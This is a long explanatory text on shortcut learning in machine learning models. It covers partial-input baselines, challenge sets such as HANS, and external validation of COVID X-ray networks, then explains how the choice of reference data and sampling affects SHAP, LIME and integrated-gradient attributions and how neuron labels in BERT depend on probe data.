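Researchers have used this test widely in textual inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A model that sees only the hypothesis should have little evidence for the right label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It was 67.0% accurate on SNLI, a dataset whose premises are photograph captions and whose most common label accounts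 for 34.3% of examples. On the two test sets of the more varied MultiNLI, it was 53.9% and 52.3% accurate, while the most common label accounts for about 35% of examples.

The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To write a contradiction quickly, they often added a negation or said that someone was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis they added a purpose, and for an entailment they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" or "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, because the entailment in their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and the neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick".

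Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the full models relied heavily on the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier. That is likely, although some of the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily fix the dataset. For example, removing all contradictions that contain "no" would make the word a sign that the label is not contradiction.

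Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets. On six, the hypothesis-only model scored higher than always giving the most common label would. On one of them, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences, 80.6%. The comparison with the most common label matters because a model can score well by giving that label every time, as this one did on another dataset, where it scored 85.3%.

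A high score does not always indicate a shortcut. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might judge a hypothesis by what it knows about the world. For example, one of their datasets contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a biologist would call true without reading any premise. Whether using such knowledge is a right reason depends on whether the task is to judge if the hypothesis is true or only if it follows from the premise.

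Xiao and colleagues applied the test to photographs. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and covered the object with a black patch or pieces of the background. Models trained on these images were about 40 to 50% accurate, while random guessing gives 11%.

A partial-input baseline measures how well labels can be predicted from part of the input, but another model trained on complete inputs may rely less on that part. Xiao and colleagues found that models trained on their nine-class photographs classified 42 to 46% of background-only images correctly, compared with 12 to 21% for models trained on the whole of ImageNet. To measure reliance on the background when the object was visible, they cut out the objects and pasted them onto either backgrounds from the same class or random ones, so that the pasting itself would not explain the difference.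 Accuracy was lower on random backgrounds than on same-class ones, by 13 to 22 points for the nine-class models and 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet models. More accurate models tended to have smaller drops.

About 35% of the original images needed the background for a correct answer. Training on random backgrounds reduced this dependence but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. As with the earrings, someone has to decide whether reducing the dependence is worth the lower accuracy.

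### Medical questions without the image

For a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, a similar test that needs no training is to ask a benchmark's questions without the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test, among others, on six leading models and six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly without the image. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models could be at least as brittle as older ones, despite scoring higher.

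A model that correctly answers a question about a scan without seeing the image may have guessed, picked up a clue in the wording of the options, or seen the benchmark during training. It may also have used legitimate medical knowledge, for instance that one diagnosis is much more common at the patient's age. Only some of these are shortcuts, but none involves reading the scan, so answering such a question correctly is poor evidence that a model can read scans.

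The test does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one. To check that, one could swap in an image with a different correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the model is probably relying on the text.

### Why a low partial-input score does not clear a dataset

Some shortcuts are visible only in the complete input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with altered versions of SNLI. One version has three copies of each example, each with a different label and with the name of that label in place of the premise. A hypothesis-only model is given the same sentence with all three labels, so it can do no better than chance, while a model given both sentences can get the label from the premise.

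A premise-only model would catch that trick, so they devised another. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

| Code word in premise | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

Each cell gives the code word in the hypothesis. Each code word appears equally often with each label, so neither sentence's code word alone predicts the label. The two together determine it, so a model that uses both can be perfectly accurate without understanding either sentence.

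Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI. A classifier built on BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. With the hypothesis and just the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. For example, it learned that "The young boy is crying" is a contradiction when the premise ends in "camera", because people in captions usually smile at cameras. Not every such gain is clearly a shortcut. In another example, the noun "train" helps the model accept that a boy is playing with toys, and the premise does mention a toy train.

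A low partial-input score therefore rules out only strong clues in the part of the input the model was given, and only those that this model could learn. In SNLI, for example, Gururangan and colleagues noticed that all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, but for only 0.2% of the other examples. A model given only one of the two sentences can't detect this overlap.

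### Examples built to break the shortcut

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models used this overlap, so they built HANS, a test set in which relying on it leads to wrong answers. They had reason to expect the problem in models trained on MultiNLI, because among the training examples whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can learn them as a special case and still treat overlap as a sign of entailment elsewhere.

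HANS covers three such rules. The *lexical overlap* rule is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The *subsequence* rule also requires them to appear there as one unbroken string, and the *constituent* rule requires that string to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made sense in any combination, so that a model could not succeed by spotting an absurd hypothesis. They used a verb in a grammatical pattern only if it appeared in that pattern at least 50 times in the training data.

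They trained four models on MultiNLI. The best, BERT, was then one of the strongest language models and scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. HANS has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Rule | Example for which the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right (%) | BERT when it fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." | 95 | 16 |
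| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." | 98 | 16 |

The six separate accuracies show that BERT answered "entailment" almost regardless of the meaning. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", it was never right. The mean of the six accuracies is about 55%, which on its own might suggest that BERT was guessing.

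To check whether the sentences are odd enough to confuse anyone, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to people. Accuracy averaged 97% for three linguists and 76% for 95 crowd workers, so HANS is harder than MultiNLI, on which crowd workers score 92%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the rules do not explain their mistakes.

The weakness came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds as those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS. But it had partly learned the templates. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did, and BERT got every passive sentence that did entail it wrong. A challenge set stops being informative once developers train on examples like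 those in it.

Building a set like HANS takes more work than a partial-input baseline, and someone has to suspect the shortcut first. But the set tests the model people intend to use, and the model's failures indicate which rule it follows.

### Data from another source

The most expensive test is to collect data from somewhere else. It can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, if they do not hold in the new place. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) applied this test to networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several teams had reported high accuracy with such networks but had taken their positive and negative cases from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

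DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset in the same way. It had 408 positive X-rays, mostly copied from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH Clinical Center. They built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new X-rays from both.

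The networks did well on X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. Those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish X-rays. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on their own data and poorly on the first dataset, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from one region.

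Such a drop can have causes other than shortcuts. The label may mean different things in different datasets. Patients whose X-rays appear in publications probably have visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. But the gap persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also did not shrink when they tried simpler models, which may be less prone than large networks to learning shortcuts. Heatmaps, and experiments in which they altered the images, showed that the networks used the "left" and "right" markers on the X-rays and the height of the patient's shoulders.

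Unlike the markers, patient position differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that used it would keep some of its accuracy on the external test. Position therefore passes the stability criterion, at least between these two sources, but any radiologist would reject it as medically irrelevant. For this reason, a good external score would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues infer that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, since half of it disappeared on the external test and some of the rest must have come from shortcuts that both datasets share. They did not measure how much came from those shared shortcuts.

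An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can check a dataset for it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each test for one feature, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative cases, the feature predicts the label. The detectives found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive cases for the Spanish dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built, but they took their negative cases from a different collection. Combining part of a dataset that is free of a shortcut with images from elsewhere can introduce one.

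## Choosing the reference data for feature attributions

An auditor who has found a shortcut in the data must still check whether the model uses it. Feature attributions can help, but most of them require reference data, and the auditor's choice of that data can change which feature scores highest.

### Shapley values

The most widely used attributions are *Shapley values*. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings.

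To calculate these attributions, we need to know what the model would output if it had only some of the features. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so we fill in the missing features with values from the reference data. The *value function* v(S) is the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values from the input and the others come from the reference data. With 100 reference examples, the software makes 100 mixed inputs, runs the model on each and averages the outputs.

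Adding feature i to S changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The change can depend on which features are already in S, so the Shapley value φᵢ averages it over all the orders in which one could add the features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the reference data.

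For example, suppose the model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (3, 5), so the output is 11. Because the model is linear, only the means of the reference data matter.

| Features that keep their values | v(S), reference mean (0, 0) | v(S), reference mean (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 |
| x₁ | 6 | 7 |
| x₂ | 5 | 11 |
| Both | 11 | 11 |

With a reference mean of (0, 0), adding x₁ raises the output by 6 and adding x₂ raises it by 5, in either order, so the attributions are 6 and 5. With a reference mean of (3, 1), adding x₁ changes nothing and adding x₂ raises the output by 4, so the attributions are 0 and 4. The most important feature changes from x₁ to x₂, although the model and the input are the same. Both explanations are correct, but the first explains why the output is 11 instead of 0, and the second why it is 11 instead of 7.

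The choice of reference can also change the signs of the attributions, as Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) show in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*. Their model adds up four numbers, and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4). With a reference of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. When the reference is 100 random examples with values between 0 and 10, all four attributions are negative because each input number is below the reference average of about 5.

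Geada and colleagues also explained a model that predicts house prices in California. Using a random sample of the training data as the reference gave much the same attributions as using all 16,512 training examples. When they generated reference examples for which the model predicted the lowest price in the data, almost all the attributions became positive. The attributions now described what made a house more expensive than the cheapest ones. Geada and colleagues suggest that a lender could similarly compare a rejected applicant with one whom the model would certainly accept.

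A poor choice of reference data can hide a shortcut. In the earlier 49/1/1/49 data, the shortcut is present in 2% of the examples with label A and 98% of those with label B. Suppose the shortcut is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a linear model gives it a weight of w. For an input with the shortcut, the shortcut's attribution is 0.98w if all the reference examples have label A, 0.5w if they come from the whole dataset, and 0.02w if they all have label B. An auditor who compares a pneumonia X-ray only with other pneumonia X-rays could therefore miss a shortcut that the model relies on heavily.

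### Independent and conditional draws

The auditor must also decide how to fill in the missing features. *Independent draws* take their values from a random reference example, regardless of the values of the features in S. *Conditional draws* take them from their distribution among examples that match the input on the features in S. For instance, if S contains a patient's age of 80, independent draws may add a pregnancy, but conditional draws will not.

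These methods can disagree about whether a model uses a feature at all. Suppose that f(x) = x₁, that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data, that both have a mean of zero, and that the input is (1, 1). Either way, v is 0 with no features and 1 with x₁ alone or with both. The methods differ on v({2}):

- With independent draws, x₁ averages to 0 even when x₂ is 1. So v({2}) = 0, adding x₂ never changes the output, and the attributions are (1, 0).
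- With conditional draws, x₁ must be 1 when x₂ is 1, so v({2}) = 1. Each feature raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for independent draws. They point out that a program's inputs cause its output, however the things they measure are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, we should set its value without changing the others, as independent draws do. Conditional draws change the other inputs to match, so x₂ gets credit for the effect of x₁. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP package in 2017, had used independent draws as an approximation to conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method and that attempts to improve on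 it were a mistake.

They also tested both methods on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Independent draws came closer to this value. But for a linear model, Shapley values with independent draws are meant to equal exactly this value, so using it as the standard assumes the disputed point.

The main argument for conditional draws is that independent draws create inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's output for such inputs may be meaningless. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this on 10,000 artificial examples with 20 features each. In 99% of the examples, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. Their model detected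 the outliers with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five highest attributions.

Independent draws produced wrong explanations a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional draws had a far lower error rate. The independent draws failed because mixing two normal examples often produces features that are inconsistent with each other, so the procedure itself created outliers.

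Conditional draws use only realistic inputs, so they give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all of those inputs. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then altered it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features carried much of the same information. The attribution for sex in the altered network was zero with independent draws, but with conditional draws it was similar to the original network's. Someone checking for discrimination might prefer the conditional explanation, because the two networks treated people almost identically.

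For an auditor looking for shortcuts, the same property is usually a disadvantage. In the earlier models with two identical features, whose weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, independent draws give attributions of (w₁, w₂) for the input (1, 1), but conditional draws always give (0.5, 0.5). So if x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is the shortcut, conditional draws give the same explanation for a model that uses only the core feature as for one that uses only the shortcut.

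Conditional attributions measure how much each feature reveals about the label. Frye and colleagues show that, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, v(S) approaches the probability of the label given only the features in S. They checked this on a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. They trained a separate model for every set of features and calculated the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature. These gains agreed with the conditional attributions averaged over the data.

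*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", a distinction it attributes to Chen and colleagues (2020). An auditor who wants to know what a particular model relies on should start with independent draws. Conditional draws are more useful for finding which features carry information about the label, including features the model could have used but didn't.

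### Ruling out impossible inputs

Independent draws still produce unrealistic inputs. RelShap, a method proposed by Lee and colleagues, starts from independent draws but excludes combinations that break a known rule in the data. In their example, a lender records each applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older), which depends entirely on age. To explain the rejection of a 35-year-old, SHAP sometimes combined that age with "older" from another record, and life stage got the highest attribution, about 0.23. RelShap fills in "middle" whenever the age is fixed at 35. With this rule, life stage got an attribution of zero and age ranked first.

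Lee and colleagues then built a model that depended only on age for every possible applicant, but also responded to life stage when the two conflicted. They measured how often each method evaluated a conflicting combination:

| Method | Combinations that broke the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| SHAP with independent draws | 31.8 |
| SHAP with estimated conditional draws | 4.8 |
| ManifoldShap, which keeps inputs within an estimate of the realistic region | 5.1 |
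| RelShap | 0 |

Only RelShap ranked age first for every applicant, however strongly the model responded to conflicts. The result for conditional draws also shows that errors in estimating the conditional distribution affect the attributions. The true distribution would never combine an age of 35 with "older", but software has to estimate it from data.

This test assumes that only the model's behaviour on possible applicants matters. But the model did respond to life stage on impossible inputs, so SHAP's attributions partly described how the program really behaves. RelShap also has the same limitation as conditional draws when a shortcut and a core feature are exact copies. Given a rule that the two must be equal, it produces attributions of (0.5, 0.5), whichever one the model uses.

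RelShap can discover rules in the data automatically, but Lee and colleagues warn that it may find false ones in small datasets. A perfect spurious correlation would look just like a rule. An auditor should therefore accept rules that hold by definition, such as the link between age and life stage, and reject those that only happen to hold in the sample.

### A single baseline

*Integrated gradients*, another common method, compares the input x with a single baseline x′ and needs no missing features. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the result by the change in the feature:

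IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for the baseline x′. If the baseline is a black image, a black mark in the corner of a photograph gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. With a white baseline, the same happens to white marks.

Several baselines can give a neutral model output but lead to different explanations, so neutrality alone may not be enough to choose one. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0). The change in output is attributed entirely to x₁ with the first baseline and entirely to x₂ with the second, because only that feature differs from the input.

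| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) |

From (1, 0), for example, only x₂ differs from the input, so x₂ receives all the attribution. An auditor with no reason to prefer one baseline can use several real examples as baselines and report how much the attributions vary. The points on the line between a baseline and the input are still blends of the two, though, and may be as unrealistic as the mixtures that independent draws produce.

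### LIME's samples

LIME's explanations also depend on a choice of data, although it doesn't compare the input with a fixed reference. It fits a linear model to perturbed samples, giving more weight to those closer to the input. The *kernel width* determines how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the input.

Suppose a model outputs 0.1x₁, plus 1 if x₂ is greater than 2, and we want to explain its output at (0, 0). Assume LIME has plenty of samples in every direction and weights them by a bell curve, whose standard deviation is the kernel width. The fitted slope for x₁ is 0.1 at any kernel width. The slope for x₂ is 0.054 at a width of 1, because samples beyond the jump at x₂ = 2 get little weight, and 0.121 at a width of 2. Doubling the width therefore makes x₂ rank above x₁ instead of below it. Neither width is correct in general, since the narrower kernel describes the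 model's behaviour near the input and the wider one includes a jump further away.

LIME's explanations also depend on how it perturbs the input. For tabular data, LIME usually uses the training data to decide how far to move each feature. Geada and colleagues designed a version that works without training data. It draws new values from a normal distribution around the original value, with a standard deviation of only 1% of that value. The model may then give nearly all the samples the same label, leaving too little variation for the linear model to fit. If no more than 10% of the samples get the positive label, this version perturbs more features at once and doubles the number of samples.

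As Geada and colleagues note, LIME can give different explanations for the same input from run to run because its samples are random. Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. To see how much of the explanation depends on chance, an auditor has to run LIME with different seeds.

### The size of the reference sample

Shapley values also vary by chance when the reference data are a random sample. In the earlier example with f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (3, 5), suppose the features are uncorrelated in the population, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The true attributions are 6 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. With 100 reference examples, their standard errors are 1 and 0.5, and x₂ gets the larger attribution in about 19% of samples. With 1,600 examples, the standard errors are a quarter as large, and this happens in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

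The SHAP documentation suggests using 100 reference examples. To check whether this is enough, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a small neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They varied the reference sample from 100 to 1,000 examples, drew 100 samples of each size, and used each sample to explain the predictions for 13,476 admissions. They ranked the variables by the total size of their attributions, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared every pair of rankings. One score measured whether the same variables appeared in each quarter, and a stricter one measured whether neighbouring variables appeared in the same order. Both scores equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

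| Reference examples | Total variance of age's attributions | Same variables in each quarter | Same order within quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Larger samples made the ranking more stable, but the exact order still varied with 1,000 examples. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle two. Yuan and colleagues used only one dataset and one model, so their numbers are not a general guide to how many examples are enough.

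Later work on more datasets found that the effect of changing the reference sample varied widely among them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026) kept each trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, each with a different random sample of 100 reference examples. They compared every pair of runs for each input. For one type of neural network, the leading feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit, a dataset of 988 loan applicants, and in 5.9% on a diabetes dataset with 392 patients. On Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers, it differed in 42.9%.

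The attributions changed little between runs, but even a small change can reorder features with similar scores, and Hwang and colleagues found many small attributions on Give Me Some Credit. Feature rankings weren't reliably more stable for confident predictions, and for several models on this dataset they varied more than for uncertain ones. Increasing the reference sample from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed from 49% to 19%.

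More reference data can't remove every source of variation. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets S, so software usually evaluates only some of them when n is large. On German Credit, which has 16 features, Hwang and colleagues used all the training data as the reference but evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets. For neural networks, the top three features still differed between runs in about 9 to 13% of comparisons.

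To save computing time, people often divide the training data into clusters and use the cluster centres as the reference. The explanations then vary less between runs, but they can differ from the one obtained with all the training data. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The top three features differed from those obtained with all the training data in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres, but in only 6% when they used random samples. Geada and colleagues had found little difference between these choices in their house-price example, so the effect depends on the data or the model. A cluster centre can combine values that never occur together in a real example, and Hwang and colleagues point out that using such centres changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

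For time series, grouping related measurements may make explanations less sensitive to the choice of reference data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared explanations of one input from each of four datasets while changing the reference data ten times. Standard SHAP's explanations varied the most, while those from a method that scores groups of related measurements over stretches of time were consistently stable. However, group scores can't show which measurement within a group the model used, and four inputs are too few to establish how general the improvement is.

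### From the question to the report

The auditor should first write down the comparison that the question implies. "Why did the model reject this applicant?" usually means "why this applicant and not the ones it accepted?", so the reference data should be accepted applicants. To find out whether a pneumonia model uses the hospital's marks, the auditor needs X-rays from other hospitals, which lack those marks. The comparison also determines how to fill in missing features. If the question is what the model relies on, drawing them independently is a reasonable default, but the auditor should check for impossible combinations.

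The next step is to draw reference examples that match the comparison, and to record where they came from and how many there are. People can use skewed reference samples to mislead auditors, so auditors are safer drawing the sample themselves than accepting one from the developer.

Matching the reference data to the case being explained may make attributions less variable, although the evidence is mixed. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compared random reference data with data similar to the anomaly. At a medical clinic, similar data reduced the variation in attributions by about 36% for three versions of SHAP and by 18% for LIME, though the LIME reduction could easily have been chance. Results for a retail store were mixed. The study measured variation between anomalies, not between repeated explanations of the same anomaly, so part of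 the reduction may only mean that different anomalies received more similar explanations.

The auditor should then repeat the explanation with fresh reference samples while keeping the model and the input fixed. Five runs were enough for Hwang and colleagues to find disagreements, though more would give a better estimate of how common they are. Each run can require a lot of computation, which rises in proportion to the number of reference examples. One run for the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so it may be better to explain fewer cases several times than all of them once.

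If the conclusion is meant to cover the training procedure and not just one trained model, the auditor also has to retrain the model. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed explanations more than new reference samples did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Overall rankings, which average attributions over many inputs, can also depend on which inputs the auditor explains. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 retrained models when the explained examples stayed the same, compared with 37% when each model had its own training-test split. The paper attributes the increase to the explained examples, but the change in training data could also have contributed.

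Finally, the report should include the spread of the attributions. *RoSHAP* (2026) points out that most existing methods focus on averages or rankings instead of the full distribution of scores across samples. Hwang and colleagues give a more informative example, which summarises five runs with 100 reference examples each for a German Credit applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with probability 0.94.

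| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

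The attributions for this applicant are unusually unstable. For the median applicant in the same data, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. For this applicant, no feature was, so the lender can't honestly give a single main reason for the decision. The ranges for the first three features overlap almost completely, so the auditor should report those features as tied unless larger reference samples separate them.

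## Choosing the examples used to name neurons and concepts

Feature attributions score the parts of an input, but an auditor can also look inside the model to see what its parts respond to. If one part of a pneumonia network is active only when an X-ray shows a metal token, the auditor has found a possible shortcut without suspecting it beforehand. Researchers usually name such parts after the examples that activate them, so the name depends on the examples they have.

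### From top examples to a name

A *neuron* is the smallest part of a network and outputs one number, its activation, for each input. To name a neuron, researchers run probe data through the model, sort the examples by activation and describe what the top ten or twenty have in common. They can do the same for a *direction*, which combines many neurons. The activation along a direction is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, where h is the list of the neurons' activations for an input and v is a list of weights, one per neuron. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

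Suppose a direction's activation is 3 for questions about songs, 2 for sentences that open with a date, 1 for sentences in which someone takes an object out of a pocket, and 0 for everything else. Researchers will name the direction after songs if their probe data contain all of these. They will name it after dates if they use an encyclopedia that has no questions, and they may name it after pockets if they use novels. Each name fits the examples that activate the direction most in that dataset but leaves out other inputs that activate it.

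### One neuron with three names

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a real neuron much like this. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran each sentence through BERT and recorded the 768 activations that its last layer produces for the sentence as a whole.

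Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events and began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, characters took out objects, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Someone with only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear name.

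Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences to see how common this was. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set.

| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
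|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed from one collection to another. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, whereas a neuron with a single meaning would have had one. Random directions were as easy to name as neurons, so a clear pattern is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron as a unit of meaning.

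Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main cause of the illusion is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, since a simple linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's activations which collection it came from. Each collection therefore has different sentences at its edge. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained even when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

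The annotators also contributed to it. One found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes steadily more common along a direction, whatever the starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region occupied by one dataset. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common. Any of them can produce ten top sentences with a shared theme, so annotators can't tell from the top sentences alone which kind they have found.

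The whole range of activations is more informative. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal bands, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four for only about 1.6% of pairs, though that is roughly 25 times what we would expect if the trends in different collections were unrelated.

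BERT therefore has directions whose meaning holds across kinds of text, though far fewer than there appear to be from one collection. The words with the most such trends were mostly grammatical, such as "can", "is" and "that", which an annotator would hardly notice in ten sentences about songs.

Real text may also activate a neuron over only a small part of its range. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adjusted artificial inputs to activate single BERT neurons as strongly as possible. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.3, about 3% as much. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that naming a neuron after a word is unfaithful. However, their artificial inputs were unlike any word, and an auditor mainly needs to know how the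 model behaves on inputs it will actually receive. Shapley values have the same problem when they rely on unrealistic inputs.

### More varied text

One remedy is to draw the top examples from a broad mixture of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* for two older families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They gave the models 10,000 passages from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic papers, and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. They chose neurons that promote one particular next word, because these seemed more likely to have a constant meaning. Every set of top passages came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 37 of the 50 sets came from three to five.

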